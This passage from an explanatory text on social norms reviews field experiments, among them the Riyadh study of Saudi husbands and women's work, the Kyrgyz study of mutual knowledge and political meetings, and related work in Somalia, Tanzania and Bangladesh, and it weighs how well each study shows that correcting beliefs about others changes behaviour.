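The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her about jobs outside the home. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23.5 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 32.0 per cent of those who had (p = 0.033). The true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The persuasion rate is about 11 per cent.

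If the figure worked by correcting beliefs, it should have had little effect on men who had overestimated support. Their sign-up rate was 31 per cent without the figure and 28 per cent with it, while the rate among the other men rose from 21 to 34 per cent. This fits the explanation, but only 126 men had overestimated support, and the difference in the figure's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

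The figure might instead have changed the men's own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again. But the effect was just as large among men who already approved of women working. Men might also have concluded that more firms would hire women, but the figure barely changed their estimates of how many firms had suitable workplaces.

To check whether men had exaggerated their approval of women working, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country. When asked directly, 82 per cent of one group agreed with a statement supporting women's work. A second group saw that statement in a list with three unrelated ones and reported only how many of the four they agreed with. A third group saw only the three unrelated statements and reported how many they agreed with. The difference between the second and third groups' average counts implies that 80 per cent supported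 women's work, so men seem to have exaggerated only slightly.

A further survey of 703 men suggests why the mistake persists. Actual support was 84 per cent. Men who discussed the subject very often with male friends and relatives guessed 80 per cent on average, while those who discussed it very rarely guessed 44 per cent. Not discussing the subject may keep people misinformed, but men who think others disapprove may also avoid discussing it.

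### Three to five months later

Interviewers later reached 381 of the men by phone:

| What the husband reported | Had not seen the figure | Had seen the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
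| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

Some of these percentages represent very few people. Only thirteen wives had been to an interview, and eleven of them were married to men who had seen the figure. The difference in employment, 18 wives against 14, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The study was too small to show whether more women ended up working.

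The extra applications do not prove that beliefs stayed changed, because more of these wives were receiving emails about jobs, which may explain the increase. The last two rows are better evidence. Emails about jobs have no obvious connection with driving lessons, and men who had seen the figure still gave higher guesses about their neighbours months later. But they put neighbours' support at 57 per cent, far below the 87 per cent they had seen for their own session. They seem to have treated the men in the hotel as only a rough guide to the neighbourhood.

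### The same news for women

In early 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring women to conduct interviews for a day. The company phoned 291 women and offered each a choice between interviewing people by phone from home for 200 riyals and interviewing them face to face in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport. All the women heard that the company supported women's employment. A random half also heard that 82 per cent of young married men in the national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home.

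This news raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up to work there from 15 to 27 per cent. Unlike the sign-ups in Riyadh, this outcome is actual work outside the home, and it comes from the company's records rather than from husbands' reports. But the work lasted only a day, and the researchers did not measure the women's beliefs. A woman who heard the figure may have worried less about gossip, or she may have concluded that her own husband would probably agree.

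*A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023), a later study in Riyadh, surveyed 477 students at King Saud University. Like the husbands, these students underestimated how many people thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. But most also thought that family life suffers when a mother works full-time. Only 14 per cent of the men and 23 per cent of the women disagreed. The students did not overestimate how common this view was, and many of those who guessed wrongly underestimated it.

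The researchers showed half of the students the true level of support for women working. The figures did not change how likely students thought they were to have a job at 25 or 30, or how much they would pay for help with a CV. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because 278 of the 477 students were men, and the figures had little bearing on their own careers. Students also put their chance of working at 30 above 80 per cent already, which left little room for an increase.

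Seeing the figures also changed a related belief. Students who had not seen them guessed, on average, that 29 per cent of male students rejected the idea that a young child suffers if the mother works. Those who had seen them guessed 21 per cent (p = 0.002). Most of the drop came from male students' guesses. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that these men preferred to believe that few women would compete with them for jobs. This explanation is speculative, but the result shows that correcting one belief about a norm can make a related belief more pessimistic.

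Alkhuzam and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Monira Aloud and three co-authors with women at a Saudi university. The women underestimated their fellow students' ambitions, and learning the truth made them expect to work more. The information corrected a first-order belief because it was about what other women planned to do. Women deciding whether to work may therefore respond to both what others plan to do and what they approve of.

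### Telling people what their neighbours have heard

The husbands in Riyadh answered the survey in the same room at the same time, so a man who saw the true figure could reasonably have assumed that the others were seeing it too. Whether he signed up may therefore have depended on a third-order belief about what the other men now thought men in general approved of. As in the wedding-feast village, correcting people privately can fail when they expect their neighbours to keep enforcing a norm out of ignorance.

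Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, tried to change these beliefs separately. They interviewed 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan, of whom 92 per cent thought women should be more active in politics. On average, the women guessed that 69 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men agreed. They thought their neighbours would guess 61 per cent for women and 41 per cent for men.

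The researchers had asked 13 social scientists to estimate how many people wanted women to be more active in politics. They told some of the women the lowest estimate, 1 in 10, and the others the highest, 7 in 10. They also told a random half of each group that many of their neighbours had heard the same thing. Hager and colleagues call this *mutual knowledge*, which requires only that people know a fact and know that others know it. Common knowledge also requires them to know that others know that they know it, and so on without end. A few days later, the researchers recorded which women came to a village meeting about community grants.

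### A model with two stages

The researchers' model explains why it might matter what the neighbours have heard. A woman first decides whether to attend, and her neighbours then praise her, punish her or do nothing. They praise her only if they privately approve of her decision and think the village does too, and they punish her only if they privately disapprove and think the village does too. If their own view conflicts with what they think the village's view is, they do nothing.

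In the first stage, she attends if

γ + s − δ₁ × (chance of punishment) + δ₂ × (chance of praise) > 0

Here γ is what she gains from attending, minus any time or effort it takes, and s is 1 if she thinks women should be politically active and 0 if not. δ₁ is how much punishment would hurt her, and δ₂ is how much she would enjoy praise.

Suppose that γ + s is spread evenly from −3 to 3 among the women, that punishment costs 2 and that praise is worth 1. Attendance then depends on what the women believe about their neighbours:

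| Neighbours' private view | What neighbours think the village wants | Expected reaction | Women who attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Women in politics | Praise | 67% |
| Approve | No women in politics | None | 50% |
| Disapprove | Women in politics | None | 50% |
| Disapprove | No women in politics | Punishment | 17% |

In the model, attendance rises from 17 to 50 per cent if women learn that their neighbours privately approve but still think those neighbours believe the village is opposed. It rises to 67 per cent if they also learn that the neighbours know the village approves. The model therefore predicts that private information will have some effect, and a larger one when people know that others have heard it too. This is less pessimistic than the second version of the wedding-feast village, where private correction had no effect.

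### What happened in Kyrgyzstan

The two estimates differed by 60 percentage points, but across all the women, those who heard the high estimate raised their guess about support by an average of only 5.1 points more than those who heard the low one. Among women who heard nothing about their neighbours, the difference was about 4 points.

The researchers' main regression gives roughly these attendance rates:

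| Estimate she heard | Heard nothing about neighbours | Heard that neighbours knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| 7 in 10 | 17.9% | 17.0% |

Among women who heard nothing about their neighbours, those given the high estimate were slightly less likely to attend, though the difference could be due to chance. Among women who also heard that their neighbours knew the estimate, those given the high one were 1.6 percentage points more likely to attend. Knowing that others had heard the estimate raised the effect of the high estimate on attendance by 3 percentage points (p = 0.098), though the true figure could be from about −0.5 to 6.5.

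Most of that change came from women who heard the low estimate. When Hager and colleagues analysed this group separately, they found that learning that neighbours had heard the estimate lowered attendance by 3.6 points (p = 0.006). Attendance was highest among women who had heard privately that almost nobody wanted women in politics. The experiment gives no evidence that publicising high support brings more women to meetings.

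According to the model, the private estimates should have affected attendance, but they did not. The simplest explanation is that they changed beliefs by only a few points. Hager and colleagues also suggest that some women may have stayed home because they expected others to go. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a similar result from a study in Hong Kong by Davide Cantoni and co-authors. People became less likely to join a protest when they learned that more others planned to join than they had expected. The same could have happened in Kyrgyzstan, but a model that includes this response can fit a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect.

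The message about neighbours also may not have changed the belief it was meant to change. Hager and colleagues report that it increased the effect of the estimates on third-order beliefs by 2.5 points (p = 0.026), based on how much each woman's answers changed during the interview. They had planned to compare the final answers, and by that measure the increase was 0.8 points and not significant. The groups had started with slightly different beliefs, which can make a comparison of changes misleading. Among women who heard the low estimate, the group whose attendance fell, final beliefs about what neighbours thought were almost the same whether or not they had heard that the neighbours knew.

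Perhaps the message made these women more certain of what their neighbours thought without changing their best guess. Hearing that researchers had been discussing women in politics with the neighbours may also have put them off. Attendance was lower with that message whichever estimate came with it, although the drop was clear only with the low estimate. The experiment is a well-designed test of an important idea, but its evidence is suggestive at best.

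### Would the neighbours really punish anyone?

Ten to twelve months later, the researchers presented vignettes to 3,760 women from the same villages. Each woman imagined that she held a certain view about women in politics and that her village agreed or disagreed with her. She then said whether she would praise women who attended a meeting, punish them, or do nothing.

When women imagined opposing female activism, about 0.3 per cent would punish those who attended if the village supported it. If the village opposed it too, that share was 1.1 points higher (p = 0.013), and the share who would praise those who attended was 3.8 points lower, down from 53 per cent (p = 0.093). Hager and colleagues emphasise punishment because the share choosing it more than tripled, but almost nobody chose it in either case. The drop in praise was larger in absolute terms, though less certain, and losing praise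 could also discourage women from attending.

More than half of the women asked to imagine that they opposed activism said they would praise those who took part. Many were probably giving their real opinions, since fewer than 7 per cent opposed women's political activity. The vignettes therefore support the model's assumption that reactions depend on the village's supposed view, but they do not show that women in these villages have much punishment to fear.

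They also measure what women would do to others, not what women expect others to do to them. The researchers did this because women in a pilot had found hypothetical questions about third-order beliefs hard to understand. That difficulty makes it less likely that people work through such beliefs step by step, though they may still act on them.

The women's own opinions may also have changed. Among those who had heard the low estimate, learning that neighbours had heard it too lowered agreement that women should be more active. The difference was 5.1 points about a year later (p = 0.038). Hager and colleagues calculate that this change could explain at most 15 per cent of the effect on attendance. They used opinions recorded long after the meeting, which are only a rough guide to what women thought when they decided whether to go.

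### Listening in public and stepping into a circle

Researchers can also make information public instead of telling people who else has heard it. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019), Eric Arias compared private and public transmission of a radio programme about violence against women in Mexico. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes. Public transmission made people more likely to reject violence and support gender equality, but also more pessimistic about whether violence would decline.

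This resembles the loudspeaker's effect on bakers in the laboratory, though the content here matters far more to the listeners. But the field comparison relied partly on a natural experiment and only partly on random assignment. People who hear a programme in public can also discuss it and see how others react, so public listening changes more than their beliefs about who has heard what.

La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an experiment in Somalia which suggests that the effect of a public event depends on what people believed beforehand. It concerned Pharaonic circumcision, one of the most severe forms of female genital cutting. At some meetings, the organiser drew a circle on the ground and asked everyone who favoured abandoning the practice to step into it. This showed families how many people wanted change and whom they might act with.

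In communities where people had been fairly optimistic about others' support, many stepped into the circle and cutting declined. Where people had been pessimistic, few stepped in and the exercise did not reduce cutting. A person who privately favours change but fears being alone will stay outside the circle, and everyone can then see how few people stepped in. A public event creates shared knowledge of how much support people are willing to show, which may be much lower than their private support.

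Some meetings began with an announcement of the share of people who supported abandoning the practice. The announcement and the circle together worked only where the announced share was larger than the share who then stepped forward. Perhaps seeing few people step forward was less discouraging when people already knew that more supported the change.

### What people do with the correction

People who learn that others also oppose a norm may seek political change instead of breaking the norm themselves. Montano's *The Politics of Gender Norms* reports an experiment with 3,000 villagers in rural Tanzania that provided accurate information about community attitudes to early marriage. The practice affects 40 per cent of women in the country, although it is widely opposed. After learning that their community agreed with them, women who opposed early marriage preferred to press political leaders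 for change rather than try to persuade their neighbours.

This makes sense, because there is little point in persuading people who already agree. Women who had not received the information but already believed that others opposed early marriage showed the same preference. Comparing women who received the information with those who did not gives stronger evidence, because women who already held this belief may have differed in other ways. The experiment measured where women directed their advocacy, not whether fewer girls married early.

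It does show that a belief can help maintain a practice without making anyone afraid of punishment. If opponents of early marriage spend their time on neighbours who already agree with them, they speak less to village leaders. A researcher who measured only whether families changed their own plans would miss this effect.

### Which belief changed

Telling people what others approve of rarely changes only one belief. A Saudi husband who learns that his neighbours approve of women working may also expect more of their wives to take jobs. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott point out that beliefs about what others approve of and what they will do are hard to separate, because people who strongly want to do something are more likely to do it. They note that the Hong Kong protest result is ambiguous for the same reason. People may have stayed at home because their presence mattered less at a large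 protest, or because joining a large protest earns less admiration than joining a small one.

Measuring both kinds of belief after the treatment helps show which one changed. In Rwanda, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Donald Green tested a radio soap opera about reconciliation. According to La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, it changed listeners' beliefs about how people should behave, including on marriage between ethnic groups, but not their perceptions of how people actually behaved. In the terms used earlier, it changed normative expectations but not empirical ones. Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires both, so that may not be enough to establish a new one.

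Other interventions change how visible an action is rather than how popular it seems. In Sierra Leone, Anne Karing gave children coloured bracelets when they received vaccinations on time. Children became 9 percentage points more likely to complete all their routine vaccinations before their first birthday. Parents couldn't learn from the bracelets how many people approved of vaccination, but they could use them to show others that they had vaccinated their children. This supports the models in which people care about their reputations, and it shows that beliefs about observers can affect behaviour even when nobody corrects a mistaken belief.

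### How long the effects last

Among the experiments that corrected beliefs, the Riyadh study has the most encouraging follow-up, at three to five months. In Kyrgyzstan, the pattern at the village meeting did not last. Hager and colleagues later recorded who attended training sessions and who applied for a grant. Telling women that their neighbours had also heard the high estimate did not significantly increase its effect on either outcome. Among women who had heard that support was high, 3.9 per cent of those who did not know that their neighbours had heard it too applied for a grant. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower among those who did know, which the model does not predict.

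Some programmes have had effects that lasted for years, but they did much more than correct people's estimates of what others think. In the Indian state of Haryana, secondary-school pupils discussed gender equality in class every three weeks for two and a half years. Their attitudes became more egalitarian, and La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that almost all of the effect remained two years after the programme ended. In Sierra Leone, community meetings about female genital cutting reduced the rate of cutting among girls by 7 to 8 percentage points three years later.

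These programmes tried to change people's own opinions as well as their beliefs about others. The pupils in Haryana also learned how to argue with their parents. The programmes' results show that norms can change within a few years, but not that a single correction would have the same effect. A brief correction might still have lasting consequences if it leads someone to do something hard to reverse, such as taking a permanent job or leaving a daughter uncut.

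### Whether a community's norm changed

In both Riyadh and Kyrgyzstan, people who received different information lived near one another. This design is efficient for comparing individuals but poor for studying a norm. If a man who has seen the true figure tells his neighbours, they may change their behaviour too. The measured effect of the information would then shrink, and it would shrink most where the news spread furthest. In Kyrgyzstan, some women heard that support was 1 in 10 while others in the same village heard that it was 7 in 10, so conversation may have cancelled out much of what they learned.

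The alternative is to treat some communities and compare them with untreated ones. Researchers did this with the Tipping Point Initiative, a programme against child marriage in rural Bangladesh, and found no statistically significant average effect on behaviour across 51 communities. The programme promoted girls' rights through coordinated work with several groups, so the result doesn't directly test whether correcting beliefs works. But it shows that engaging a whole community doesn't guarantee that its norm will tip.

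The idea of a tipping point may be too simple. If every family would abandon a practice once the same share of others had, communities should cluster at very high or very low rates. Charles Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in female genital cutting across 45 communities in Sudan and did not find it. Families may have different thresholds, which would allow a community to settle at an intermediate rate. A later study by Lindsey Novak in Burkina Faso found evidence of tipping points in some communities but not in others. Correcting beliefs about others could therefore start a cascade in one village but change only a few families in another.

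A norm may also change without disappearing. In Somalia, most families moved from Pharaonic circumcision to a less invasive form of cutting during the 1990s. Selim Gulesci and co-authors, whose analysis La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott discuss, predict that families will stay with the milder form unless something else changes. Researchers who measured only the severe form could conclude that an experiment had succeeded even if the community had settled on a new norm of milder cutting.

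Children may also learn the old norm after adults have changed their minds. Montano studied 680 Tanzanian households and found that, within a village, parents' attitudes to gender hardly predicted their children's. Children's beliefs about their parents' attitudes did predict their own, and children tended to believe that their parents were closer to the village norm than they really were. A programme that corrects what parents believe about one another could therefore leave children's mistaken beliefs about their parents uncorrected.
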